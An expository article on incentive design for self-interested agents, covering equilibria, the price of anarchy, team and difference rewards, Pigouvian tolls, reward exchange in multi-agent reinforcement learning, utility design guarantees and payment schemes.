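# Designing incentives and reward functions for self-interested agents to reach efficient outcomes

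## Games, efficient outcomes and what a principal can change

Incentive design is the study of how one party, the principal, can bring several decision-makers, the agents, to a good collective result while each agent pursues its own objective. The principal sets, at least in part, the agents' objectives or the rules they act under, but the agents choose their own actions. Examples of principals include a city that puts a toll on a crowded road, a ride-sharing company that offers its drivers a weekly bonus, and an engineer who writes reward functions (the scores that learning programs try to raise) for a fleet of robots. Economists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers all work on the problem, but *A Perspective on Incentive Design* (Ratliff, Dong and colleagues, 2018) argues that the three fields have worked largely apart, each under assumptions that suit its own tools.

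Game theory normally takes the rules as fixed and works out what the players will do. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) treats incentive design as the reverse problem of finding rules that produce a desired behaviour.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and an objective for each agent that assigns a number (the payoff) to every combination of actions. *Distributed control and game design* (Paccagnan, 2018) lists an equilibrium concept as a fourth element. The payoffs alone do not determine what happens, because how good an action is for one agent depends on what the others do.

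An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff when the others' actions are held fixed. An action that is a best response to everything the others might do is a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a combination of actions in which every agent plays a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by deviating alone. With two agents, the pair (s₁, s₂) is an equilibrium when u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(x, s₂) for every action x open to agent 1, and u₂(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₂(s₁, y) for every action y open to agent 2. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise over their actions.

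Welfare is the sum of the payoffs that count, and an outcome is efficient if it makes this sum as large as possible. An outcome meets the weaker standard of Pareto efficiency if no other outcome makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Every efficient outcome is Pareto efficient, but many Pareto-efficient outcomes have low welfare. Adding payoffs together only makes sense if a payoff of 3 is worth the same whichever agent receives it. This is often a tolerable assumption when payoffs are in money, but it may not be for other kinds of payoff.

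### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two small games show how self-interested play can lead to inefficient outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The row agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is therefore dominant for both, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Its welfare is 2, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient; even the lopsided (5, 0), with a welfare of 5, is efficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that each agent needs to know only its own payoffs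 for this argument to apply. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the same matrix to point out that a designer who only wants the agents to reach equilibrium has implicitly chosen the outcome worth 2 over the one worth 6.

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone.

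| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here no action is dominant, because stag is the best response to stag and hare is the best response to hare. Both matching outcomes are therefore equilibria, with welfare 8 and 6. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting stag is riskier. If a hunter believes the other will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3 regardless, so stag is the better choice only when p is above 75%. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats both actions as equally likely, expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare. Game theorists therefore call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant.

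So inefficiency has two different causes. In the prisoner's dilemma the good outcome is not an equilibrium at all, and the agents would leave it even if they somehow got there. In the stag hunt it is an equilibrium, and the agents may fail to find it. Two standard ratios separate the cases. The price of anarchy divides the best possible welfare by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability divides it by the welfare of the best one. For the prisoner's dilemma both are 6/2 = 3. For the stag hunt the price of anarchy is 8/6, or about 1.33, and the price of stability is 1. The gap between the two ratios is what better coordination could recover with no change to anybody's payoffs, and in the prisoner's dilemma there is no gap. (Some authors turn the fractions upside down, so that 1 is still perfect but lower is worse.)

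The prisoner's dilemma is useful here because a principal can change its payoffs. Critics of the game as a model of cooperation, including the game theorist Ken Binmore, object that a problem is unsolvable if its good outcome is not an equilibrium. That seems right for two agents who cannot change the payoffs themselves.

### What "self-interested" means when someone else wrote the objective

The agents described above need not be selfish. The University of British Columbia lecture slides *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* define a self-interested agent as one that has its own description of the states of the world it likes and acts on that description. Such an agent doesn't necessarily wish anyone harm or care only about its own benefit. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly distinguishes utility from pleasure and well-being, using the example of a mother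 who knowingly takes on hardship for her children.

"Self-interested" means even less when a principal wrote the agent's objective, because the agent maximises that objective whatever it contains. A robot rewarded for each stranger it pulls from a river counts as self-interested. Agents with altruistic objectives can still face a prisoner's dilemma. If one program must vaccinate a district, another must feed it, and both draw on the same trucks, each may do best by taking trucks early whatever the other does, yet both may deliver less than if they had shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals at all may each have less success than if they had not.

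If the principal writes the agents' objectives, the sum of their scores is a poor measure of welfare, since the principal could double it by doubling every score. Welfare then has to be based on something outside the assigned objectives, such as the interests of the people the robots serve or the payoffs the agents would have had without interference. Paccagnan therefore judges outcomes by a separate system-level function, which equals the sum of the agents' own costs in some applications but not in others.

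### Three powers

Principals differ in what they can change, and the most powerful can write the agents' objectives. Paccagnan distinguishes "programmable machines", to which a designer can assign any objective, from "strategic agents", who already have their own. Designers use games even with programmable machines, mainly because no central computer in a large system can collect all the information and issue all the orders in time. Each machine therefore has to decide using local information, and its objective determines how. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) reports that giving every machine the system's own objective is often the wrong choice. In the resource-allocation problems it covers, agents with local objectives that differ from the system objective come with significantly better guarantees about the worst equilibrium.

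A weaker principal faces agents who already have objectives, and it can only add transfers, meaning payments to them or charges on them. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a rule for the case where the principal knows the agents' costs and each agent chooses a quantity. The principal charges each agent a constant price per unit, equal to minus the slope of the agent's own cost at the target. For example, a household's discomfort from using x units of electricity at peak hours might be (x − 4)². Left alone, it uses 4 units, but the power company wants it to use 2. The slope of the discomfort at 2 is 2(2 − 4) = −4, so the price is 4. Facing a charge of 4(x − 2), the household minimises (x − 4)² + 4(x − 2), which is lowest at x = 2, where the charge is zero. The household's discomfort is now 4 instead of 0. If it is free to leave the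 scheme, the company must add a flat payment of at least 4, which does not change the household's best choice of x.

If the company does not know the discomfort function, it can try to learn it. The method of Vasileiou and colleagues alternates between prices meant to probe the agents and prices based on the current estimate, and the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The method relies on agents responding to each price as it comes, but a household that knows the company is learning from it may prefer to mislead the company. Ratliff and colleagues mention real schemes in which customers can earn money by misrepresenting their normal consumption before they are paid to cut it.

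The principal's remaining power is to write rules for agents whose preferences are unknown. The principal announces in advance how the outcome and the payments will depend on what the agents report, and tries to choose rules under which honest reports serve the agents best. The prisoner's dilemma shows why not knowing preferences is an obstacle. If the payoff for defecting alone is raised from 5 to 10, total welfare is highest when exactly one agent defects (10, against 6 for mutual cooperation). A principal who cannot tell which version the agents are playing could still force them to cooperate with a large enough fine, but would not know whether cooperation maximizes welfare.

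In all three cases, the principal usually announces first and the agents then respond. Some designs reverse part of this order and let agents act before they learn their objective.

### Whose ends the principal serves

The principal often has interests of its own, which may differ from maximising welfare. The ride-sharing platform in Ratliff and colleagues' main example designs its bonuses to maximise revenue, and Thoma and colleagues allow the designer to have any objective, with welfare and revenue as the standard cases. The prosecutor in the story behind the prisoner's dilemma is also such a principal. He offers each of two suspects a deal that makes confessing better whatever the other does, and gets two convictions. This outcome is inefficient for the suspects, but it is the one the prosecutor designed the deal to produce.

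The difference can be calculated in a simple auction. Suppose two bidders each value an item at an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The item always goes to whoever values it most, and the seller expects to earn 1/3. Garrido-Merchán recalls Roger Myerson's result that the seller earns most by refusing any bid below 1/2. This raises expected revenue to 5/12, but one time in four the item goes unsold although both bidders wanted it. A principal that controls the rules this closely can make agents behave exactly as it intends and still leave welfare lower than a simpler rule would have.

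### Three questions for every design

1. Is the efficient outcome an equilibrium?
2. Is it the only equilibrium?
3. What must the principal know, and what must it pay?

A fine illustrates all three. Suppose anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma pays a fine of t. Defection stays dominant while t is below 1. Once t is above 2, cooperation is dominant, so the efficient outcome is the only equilibrium. Between 1 and 2, the best response to a cooperator is to defect and the best response to a defector is to cooperate, so the pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one player defects. In the stag hunt, the efficient outcome is an equilibrium even without a fine. A fine on hunting hare is needed only to eliminate the hare equilibrium, which it does once it exceeds 3.

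Researchers handle multiple equilibria in different ways. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, judge a set of assigned objectives by its worst equilibrium in which no agent randomises. This cautious approach gives a guarantee that holds whichever of those equilibria the agents reach. Vasileiou and colleagues restrict themselves to cost functions with only one equilibrium. Thoma and colleagues let a shared signal coordinate the agents and assume that they play the most random of the resulting equilibria. This makes the designer's problem much easier to compute, though it is not obvious that real agents would play that equilibrium.

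Self-interested agents may not settle at any equilibrium. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The equilibrium required both players to defect every time, but they did not. Nash replied, fairly, that this showed little about a single play. A similar doubt applies to learning programs. Garrido-Merchán notes that common learning rules are guaranteed to approach only a looser kind of equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by switching permanently to one fixed action. A design that makes the desired action dominant is safer in this respect than one that merely makes it an equilibrium, because the agent does not have to predict what others will do.

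The principal may be unable to see what agents do or what they want. Economists call these problems moral hazard and adverse selection, respectively. To use the fine in the prisoner's dilemma, the principal must see who defected and know that the temptation to defect is worth 2. The cost to the principal depends heavily on which transfers are available. A credible fine above 2 costs nothing because nobody pays it in equilibrium. A principal that can only reward cooperation must give each agent more than 2 to make cooperation dominant, so it pays more than 4 in total each time to raise welfare by 4.

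## Objectives that count an agent's effect on others

A principal that writes its agents' objectives can make each agent care about its effect on the others without having to fund payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, when an agent defects on a cooperator, it gains 2 and the other loses 3. When it defects on a defector, it gains 1 and the other loses 4. Defection is attractive only because the agent's own payoff leaves out the other's loss. The principal can include that loss in the agent's objective in several ways, which differ in how easily agents can learn from the result, what the principal has to know, and how bad the worst equilibrium can be.

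### Total welfare as everyone's objective

The most direct method is a team reward, which gives every agent total welfare as its objective. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent then receives 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is now the dominant strategy because it raises an agent's reward from 5 to 6 if the other agent cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects.

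With a team reward, the efficient outcome is always an equilibrium, because no agent can raise a sum that is already as large as possible. But other outcomes can be equilibria too. Suppose two agents share the following payoff.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 |

If both play B, an agent that switches alone lowers the shared payoff from 5 to 0. Both therefore stay, and the price of anarchy is 2 even though the agents have identical interests. Two agents that can see the whole table would probably reach the payoff of 10, since A is the better choice for an agent that thinks the other will play A with probability above one third. Learning programs that have drifted to B and try changes one at a time may never reach it. Garrido-Merchán points out that a central planner doesn't have this problem, because it treats the pair of actions as a single choice. Independent agents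 would have a coordination problem even if both playing B also paid 10.

The stag hunt behaves the same way. Under a team reward, two stag hunters each receive 8, two hare hunters each receive 6, and a mismatched pair each receive 3. Hunting stag is now worthwhile if the other hunter does so with probability above 37.5%, down from 75%, but if both are hunting hare, neither gains by switching alone. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) gives the general result that when objectives are aligned with welfare in this way, the equilibria are exactly the outcomes that no single agent can improve, though several agents changing together may still improve them.

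### Difference rewards

The second weakness of a team reward is that an agent's effect on welfare is hard to detect when there are many agents. Suppose 101 agents each choose an action that adds either 0 or 1 to welfare, and all choose at random while they learn. One agent's choice changes welfare by 1, while the other hundred choices together vary it with a standard deviation of 5. The agent would have to try each action about 200 times before its effect was twice the standard error. With 10,001 agents, it would have to try each action about 20,000 times.

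David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked on this problem in their research on "collectives", large systems of learning programs judged by one overall score. Their solution was to subtract from welfare a term that the agent cannot influence. The difference reward of agent i is

Dᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(dᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where W is welfare, a is the combination of actions actually taken, a₋ᵢ is the part of it that the other agents chose, and dᵢ is a fixed default action for agent i. If the default is to do nothing, the reward measures how much worse off everyone would be had the agent not taken part. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* accordingly calls this version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

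With defection as the default, the difference rewards in the prisoner's dilemma are as follows.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The 1 in the top left cell is 6 − 5, and the 3 is 5 − 2. Cooperation is dominant, by the same margins of 1 and 3 as under the team reward. If the default were cooperation instead, a cooperator would always receive 0 and a defector would receive −1 or −3, which again gives the same margins. The default never affects which action is best, because the subtracted term depends only on what the others do. (As with any assigned scores, their sum is not welfare: it is 3 when one agent defects and only 2 when both cooperate.)

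In the example with 101 agents, a difference reward with a default contribution of 0 equals the agent's own contribution, so the agent needs to try each action only once. Contributions usually interact, however, and some noise remains. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains the effect with learnability, which is the sensitivity of an agent's reward to its own action divided by its sensitivity to other agents' actions. Replacing the team reward with the difference reward leaves the numerator unchanged and usually makes the denominator much smaller. Wolpert reports that in many experiments such objectives produced welfare up to orders of magnitude higher than team rewards did, but his analysis also identifies some relatively rare conditions under which they should do poorly.

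A variant called the aristocrat utility is the actual welfare minus the average welfare over all the actions the agent might have taken. In the prisoner's dilemma, with both actions weighted equally, an agent facing a cooperator gets 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 for cooperating and 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 for defecting. According to *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, this variant gives an even clearer signal than a single default but takes more work to evaluate, which is why a single default is used.

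Difference rewards have two limits. First, they have the same equilibria as the team reward, including the bad ones. In the game with 10 and 5 on the diagonal, if B is the default and the other agent plays B, then B earns 0 and A earns −5, so both agents playing B is still an equilibrium. Second, computing them requires knowing what welfare would have been if the agent had taken the default action. A warehouse can measure how many parcels its robots moved today, but it needs a simulator or a good approximation to estimate how many they would have moved with one robot standing still. Economists use the same subtraction in Vickrey-Clarke-Groves transfers, where the missing information comes from the agents' own reports.

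### Pigou's two roads

Economists proposed charging people for their effects on others long before engineers wrote rewards for machines. In *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2007) traces the standard example to Arthur Pigou in 1920. Many drivers travel between two towns by either a long road, which always takes one hour, or a short road, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The short road is never slower than the long one, so all the drivers take it and spend an hour on the trip.

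Total travel time is x·x + (1 − x)·1, which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take an hour and the other half take thirty minutes, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy, which for costs is the equilibrium divided by the optimum, is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Roughgarden shows that 4/3 is also the highest possible ratio for a road network of any size, as long as the delay on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the total. There is no such limit if delays can rise more steeply. When the short road takes xᵖ hours and p is large, selfish drivers still average an hour, while diverting a small fraction of them would bring the average close to zero.

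A Pigouvian toll charges each driver for the delay they cause other drivers. Travel time on the short road rises by 1 hour per unit of traffic, and at the optimum half the traffic uses that road, so the toll is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The toll is measured in hours, converted at whatever rate drivers exchange money for time. Travel time plus toll on the short road is then x + 1/2, which equals the travel time on the long road exactly when x = 1/2. Each driver now minimizes their own travel time plus the delay they cause others, and this sum is the negative of the difference reward when the default action is staying at home.

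The drivers are no better off at this point. Those on the long road still spend an hour travelling, and those on the short road spend half an hour and pay a toll equivalent to another half hour. The whole gain is the toll revenue, 1/4 per driver, and drivers benefit only if the principal returns it or spends it on them. In *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003) show that if delays are linear, unrefunded tolls do no more for drivers than closing roads would. Closing either of Pigou's roads leaves everyone with an hour's journey, so no unrefunded toll helps here. They also prove that, for traffic between a single origin and destination, suitable tolls still exist when drivers value time differently, as long as every driver cares about money at least a little.

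The assumption that each driver is negligible matters more. In an example with two drivers, each has a short road of its own, where the delay equals the number of cars. Each can also reach the other's short road through a private lane that adds a delay of 1.9. Without tolls, a driver's delay is at most 2 on its own road and at least 2.9 going round, so both stay on their own roads and total delay is 2. The Pigouvian toll makes a driver who shares a road also pay for the extra delay of 1 it causes the other. If both drivers are going round, each has a delay of 2.9. A driver who returned to its own road would share it with the other, and its delay plus toll would be 2 + 1 = 3. Both therefore keep going round, with a total delay of 5.8. The toll makes each driver take total delay into account, and total delay would rise to 5.9 if only one of them switched.

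Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) found in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* that this happens generally when drivers are few enough to count individually. They computed the highest ratio of equilibrium cost to lowest possible cost over all networks of a given kind.

| Delay on a road grows at most with | No toll | Pigouvian toll | Best toll using only that road's data | Earlier tolls using data on the whole network |
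|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of cars | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.012 | 2 |
| its square | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.101 | 5 |
| its cube | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.551 | 15 |

In each row, the Pigouvian toll has a worse guarantee than no toll. It still makes the efficient outcome an equilibrium, which the other tolls may not, but it also allows worse equilibria. These figures are for the worst possible network. As Paccagnan and colleagues acknowledge, Pigouvian tolls do become optimal on a fixed network as the number of drivers grows, so the worse guarantee matters less for a city with heavy traffic than for a depot with six trucks.

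### Letting agents keep part of their own payoff

A team reward replaces the agent's own payoff with everybody's. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied how much of that replacement is necessary. In their scheme, which they call reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent i ends up with

rᵢ′ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' payoffs).

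At s = 1, payoffs are unchanged. At s = 1/n, every agent receives the average payoff, which is a scaled-down team reward. This is also the payoff an agent would expect if it were equally likely to receive anyone's, which is a form of role uncertainty. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which cooperation is dominant.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating against a cooperator yields 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 and defecting yields 5s, so cooperation is at least as good when s is at most 3/5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5(1 − s) and defecting yields 1, so s must be at most 4/5. To meet both conditions, each agent may keep at most 60% of its own payoff. At exactly 60%, an agent facing a cooperator is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so in practice the share should be a little lower.

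The running stag hunt has no such level. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other hunts hare gets a share of the other's 3, which is 3(1 − s), while two hare hunters get 3 each. No positive s makes stag the better reply, because going after the stag alone lowers total welfare from 6 to 3, and even an agent that cared fully about the total would refuse to do that. Willis and colleagues exclude such games by defining social dilemmas as games in which one more cooperator always raises welfare. Their version of the stag hunt, in which a hunter gains something whenever the other goes for stag, has a self-interest level of 2/3.

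The share of its own payoff that an agent can keep and still have an incentive to cooperate can fall sharply as the number of agents grows. In one family of games, an agent gains 1 by defecting, while cooperating gives the other agents a total of 3, split evenly. Each agent can keep at most 75% of its payoff in a group of two, 25% in a group of ten, and about 3% in a group of a hundred. But if each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, every agent can keep 75% in a group of any size, as long as it gives the other 25% to the agent whose cooperation benefits it. Spreading the 25% over a large group would give most of it to agents whose choices don't affect the giver.

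Equal exchange also fails when the best outcome requires agents to do different things. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which welfare is highest when exactly one player defects. Equal shares treat the players alike, so they cannot determine which one should defect. Unequal shares chosen in advance can determine this, but some players may then keep only 3/11 of their own payoffs.

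#### The self-interest level of games learned by trial and error

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the level by experiment for games too complex to solve on paper. It uses three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for testing groups of learning agents. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left in a patch and stop growing back once the patch is bare. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms that benefit the eater, everybody or everybody else, depending on the mushroom's colour.

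Each agent had its own neural network and learned with a standard reinforcement learning method. The researchers first trained the agents on their own rewards, starting with one agent and gradually adding the others. This often produced selfish behaviour, which the researchers intended because they wanted to test whether reward exchange could overcome it. They then lowered s step by step, training for 9,000 episodes at each step, and repeated everything with five random seeds. Their estimate was the largest s at which total reward was not significantly below the best observed.

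In Commons Harvest the average total reward was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so the level lies between these two values. At 0.29 an agent weighs its own reward two and a half times as heavily as each other agent's. In Clean Up the level was estimated to be between 0.25 and 0.29, where total rewards were 4,613 and 4,173 respectively. One agent in Clean Up cleaned full time, picked no apples, and received reward only through its share of the other agents' rewards. Reward exchange did not help in Externality Mushrooms. Further tests showed that this environment was not a social dilemma in the required sense, because welfare was highest with one defector in the group.

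These numbers are fairly rough. The Clean Up estimate depends on counting a difference as significant at the 10% level. The result at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, so at the more usual 5% level the estimate would move up to between 0.29 and 0.33. In Commons Harvest, the seven agents never matched what a single agent had earned alone, so the best total observed was well short of the best possible one. The estimates therefore depend on the learning method as well as the game, and a better method might give different results.

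A secondary finding by Willis and colleagues may be the most useful one for a principal. When they trained fresh agents without the selfish start, agents at the estimated self-interest level did better than agents with a full team reward. They suspect that the larger personal stake makes it easier to learn which actions helped, and discourages "lazy" agents that rely on the work of others. Difference rewards address the same problem by subtracting an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Reward exchange is cruder but needs no such estimate. A principal can also have a learning algorithm search for good weights.

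### Objectives with a guaranteed share of the optimum

None of these methods rules out bad equilibria in general, but researchers in utility design can bound how bad they get across whole classes of games. The designer picks a rule for setting the agents' objectives, and the price of anarchy measures the worst equilibrium welfare, relative to the best possible, over every game in the class. Researchers in this field invert the usual ratio and divide equilibrium welfare by the best possible welfare, so a guarantee of 1/2 means that equilibrium welfare is at least half the best possible.

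The best-known guarantee covers what economists and computer scientists call valid utility games. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) lists the conditions:

- Welfare has diminishing returns, so an agent adds less the more the others are already doing.
- Each agent's objective is at least its marginal contribution, meaning the welfare that would disappear if it withdrew.
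- The objectives add up to no more than total welfare.
- Extra activity never lowers welfare.

Every equilibrium then achieves at least half the optimum. An agent's marginal contribution is a difference reward with doing nothing as the default. It meets the second condition exactly and the third because of diminishing returns.

The argument compares an equilibrium a with the best outcome o. Suppose every agent carried out its part of o on top of what it does in a. Welfare would then be at least W(o), because extra activity never reduces it. By diminishing returns, the gain over W(a) is at most the sum of what each agent's part of o would add if that agent alone switched to it. Because a is an equilibrium, no agent would score more by switching, so this sum is at most the sum of the agents' current scores, which is at most W(a). Hence W(o) ≤ 2W(a).

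Marginal-contribution objectives can leave agents in a bad equilibrium, as in a small covering game, where each site counts once however many agents cover it. Site A is worth 10, site B 9 and site C 1. Sensor 1 can watch A or B, and sensor 2 can watch A or C. The best arrangement is sensor 1 at B and sensor 2 at A, for a total of 19. But if sensor 1 is at A and sensor 2 is at C, neither will move. Sensor 1's payoff would drop from 10 to 9, and sensor 2's would drop from 1 to 0 because A is already covered. Welfare therefore stays at 11, or 58% of the optimum.

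The remedy is to reward an agent even when it duplicates another's work. Suppose two sensors at the same site each receive half the site's value. Sensor 2 now moves to A, where it gets 5 instead of 1. This reduces sensor 1's reward at A to 5, so it moves to B for 9. The best arrangement is now the only equilibrium. For two agents, this rule raises the guarantee for covering games from 1/2 to 2/3.

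With more agents, the best rule rewards each sensor less as more sensors share its site. If the number of agents is unlimited, a sensor receives the full value of a site when it is alone there, about 42% when two share the site and about 25% when three do. The guarantee is then 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) credits Martin Gairing with proving that no rule of this kind can do better in covering games. The paper also extends the result to other problems with diminishing returns, where the guarantee is at least 1 − c/e. Here c runs from 0, when returns do not diminish at all, to 1, when an extra agent at a crowded site adds nothing.

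The rule with the stronger worst-case guarantee can make the efficient outcome unstable, which marginal contributions never do. Suppose two sensors can each watch a site worth 10 or a site worth 4. Under marginal contributions they watch different sites, and welfare is 14. If sensors at the same site each receive half its value, the sensor at the lesser site prefers 5 to 4 and joins the other one, and welfare falls to 10. A principal that can steer its agents to a good starting point might therefore sensibly prefer marginal contributions despite their weaker guarantee.

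In simulations the rules did much better than their guarantees. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* tested 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles each chose between two targets and had an 80% chance of success. The worst equilibria found reached 72% for marginal contributions, against a guarantee of 56%, and 80% for the optimised rule, against a guarantee of 69%. The problems were all of one simple type, so the results are only modest evidence about other types.

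The 63% guarantee assumes that returns diminish and that agents can see what all the others are doing. If returns increase instead, as when a task needs many agents at once, the best possible guarantee is n/w(n), where w(n) is the value of n agents working together relative to one working alone. For ten agents whose joint value grows with the square of their number, that is 10/100, or 10%. Singh and Brown prove that the guarantee for covering games is at most 1/2 if even one agent cannot observe another. In that case, the simpler rule of marginal contributions still achieves 1/2, and no other rule can guarantee more, as long as at least one agent in every pair can observe the other.

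### Could the principal just dictate the actions?

An obvious objection is that a principal who knows enough to compute these objectives also knows enough to find the best actions and order the agents to take them. This is true for the two-by-two games. Anyone who can fill in the table of difference rewards for the prisoner's dilemma can see that both agents should cooperate. If the agents are machines that do what they are told, ordering them to cooperate is simpler and carries no risk of a bad equilibrium.

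In larger problems, scoring an outcome is much easier than finding the best one. To give a team reward, the principal only has to measure total welfare after the fact, and a difference reward needs one extra estimate per agent. But finding the best joint action may require comparing every combination of actions, and fifty agents with two actions each have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

The principal may also not know the whole problem when it writes the objectives. Singh and Brown note that the designer of a sensor network may know how value depends on the number of sensors at a site, but not which sites there will be or which ones each sensor can reach. The designer can still write the sharing rule in advance, and each sensor later needs only the value of the sites it can reach and the number of other sensors at each. Paccagnan and colleagues make the same case for road tolls that each depend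 only on data from that road. These tolls keep their guarantee when drivers change destination, and for linear delays their guarantee is within 1% of that of tolls that use the whole network and every driver's route.

The objection applies to Pigou's toll as usually stated, because setting it at 1/2 required first solving for the best traffic split. But the principal can instead charge a toll equal to the current traffic on the short road, x, so that travel time plus toll equals 2x. Drivers then settle at x = 1/2 without anyone having computed it. If the long road improves to take only 0.6 hours, the best split changes to x = 0.3. The responsive toll produces this split automatically (2x = 0.6), while the fixed toll of 1/2 leaves only a tenth of the drivers on the short road.

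The computational argument for writing objectives instead of giving orders is weaker than it may look. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* notes that, for the general class of problems with diminishing returns, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − c/e of the optimum in every case. A principal who gives orders and has limited computing time therefore can't guarantee much more than well-designed objectives do. But with all the information, that principal can match their guarantee, and could even simulate the agents' game and order the agents to carry out the result. The case for writing objectives therefore rests mainly on information being scattered, late or unreliable. Where the principal has full information and can reliably reach every agent, giving orders is at least as good.

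A principal can also combine the two. Roughgarden describes schemes in which the principal directs a fraction of the traffic and the remaining drivers choose for themselves. When all routes run in parallel between the same two points, controlling half the traffic is enough to keep total travel time within twice the optimum. In Pigou's example, it is enough to reach the optimum. The principal sends its half along the long road, the other drivers all take the short one, and the average travel time falls to 3/4 without a toll.

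## Payments and contracts for agents with their own objectives

Most agents already have objectives that a principal cannot rewrite, but the principal can still add payments. Their cost depends less on how much the principal promises than on which promises it has to keep. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a principal whose only resources are money and a reputation for keeping its word. Examples are a network manager who cannot alter the communication protocol and a broker who cannot change the rules of someone else's auction. The principal cannot forbid actions, change the rules or collect fines. It can only promise each agent i a non-negative payment Vᵢ(x) for each possible outcome x.

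### The price of a single outcome

An action is dominated here if some other action is never worse and sometimes better. A set of promises implements an outcome z if z is all that remains once the agents take the promised payments into account and discard their dominated actions. It is a k-implementation if the principal then pays at most k in total. The agents need very little rationality, since they don't have to predict one another, but the principal must see what every agent did, and the agents must trust it to pay.

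Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cheapest way to implement z costs

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)],

where Uᵢ is agent i's own payoff. Each term is the most that agent i could gain by deviating while the others keep to z. The proof is short. Paying agent i for any action other than zᵢ only makes zᵢ less attractive, so every payment should go to agents who play their part of z. For each combination of actions by the others, the payment must cover whatever agent i could gain by doing something else. But the others will play their parts of z too, because the principal has made those actions dominant as well. Only the payment for that one combination ever falls due, and promises for all the other combinations are free.

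In the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives a total payment of 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 to each agent, which matches the earlier figure. A flat promise of 2 to any agent that cooperates is enough.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now pays an agent as much as defecting if the other agent cooperates, and more if the other defects. A cautious principal would add a little to break the tie. Getting one agent to cooperate while the other defects is much cheaper. The defector needs no payment because it is already doing the best it can, and the cooperator gives up only 1 by not defecting too. This outcome therefore costs the principal 1 and has a welfare of 5.

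In the stag hunt, the principal can get both hunters to hunt stag at no cost by promising 3.5 to any hunter who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag then yields 4 if the other hunter does the same and 3.5 if not, while hunting hare yields 3, so hunting stag is dominant. Both hunters therefore hunt stag, and the principal pays nothing because neither does so alone. The formula gives a cost of zero for every equilibrium, because no agent can gain by deviating alone and so every term is zero. Conversely, any outcome that costs nothing to implement must be an equilibrium.

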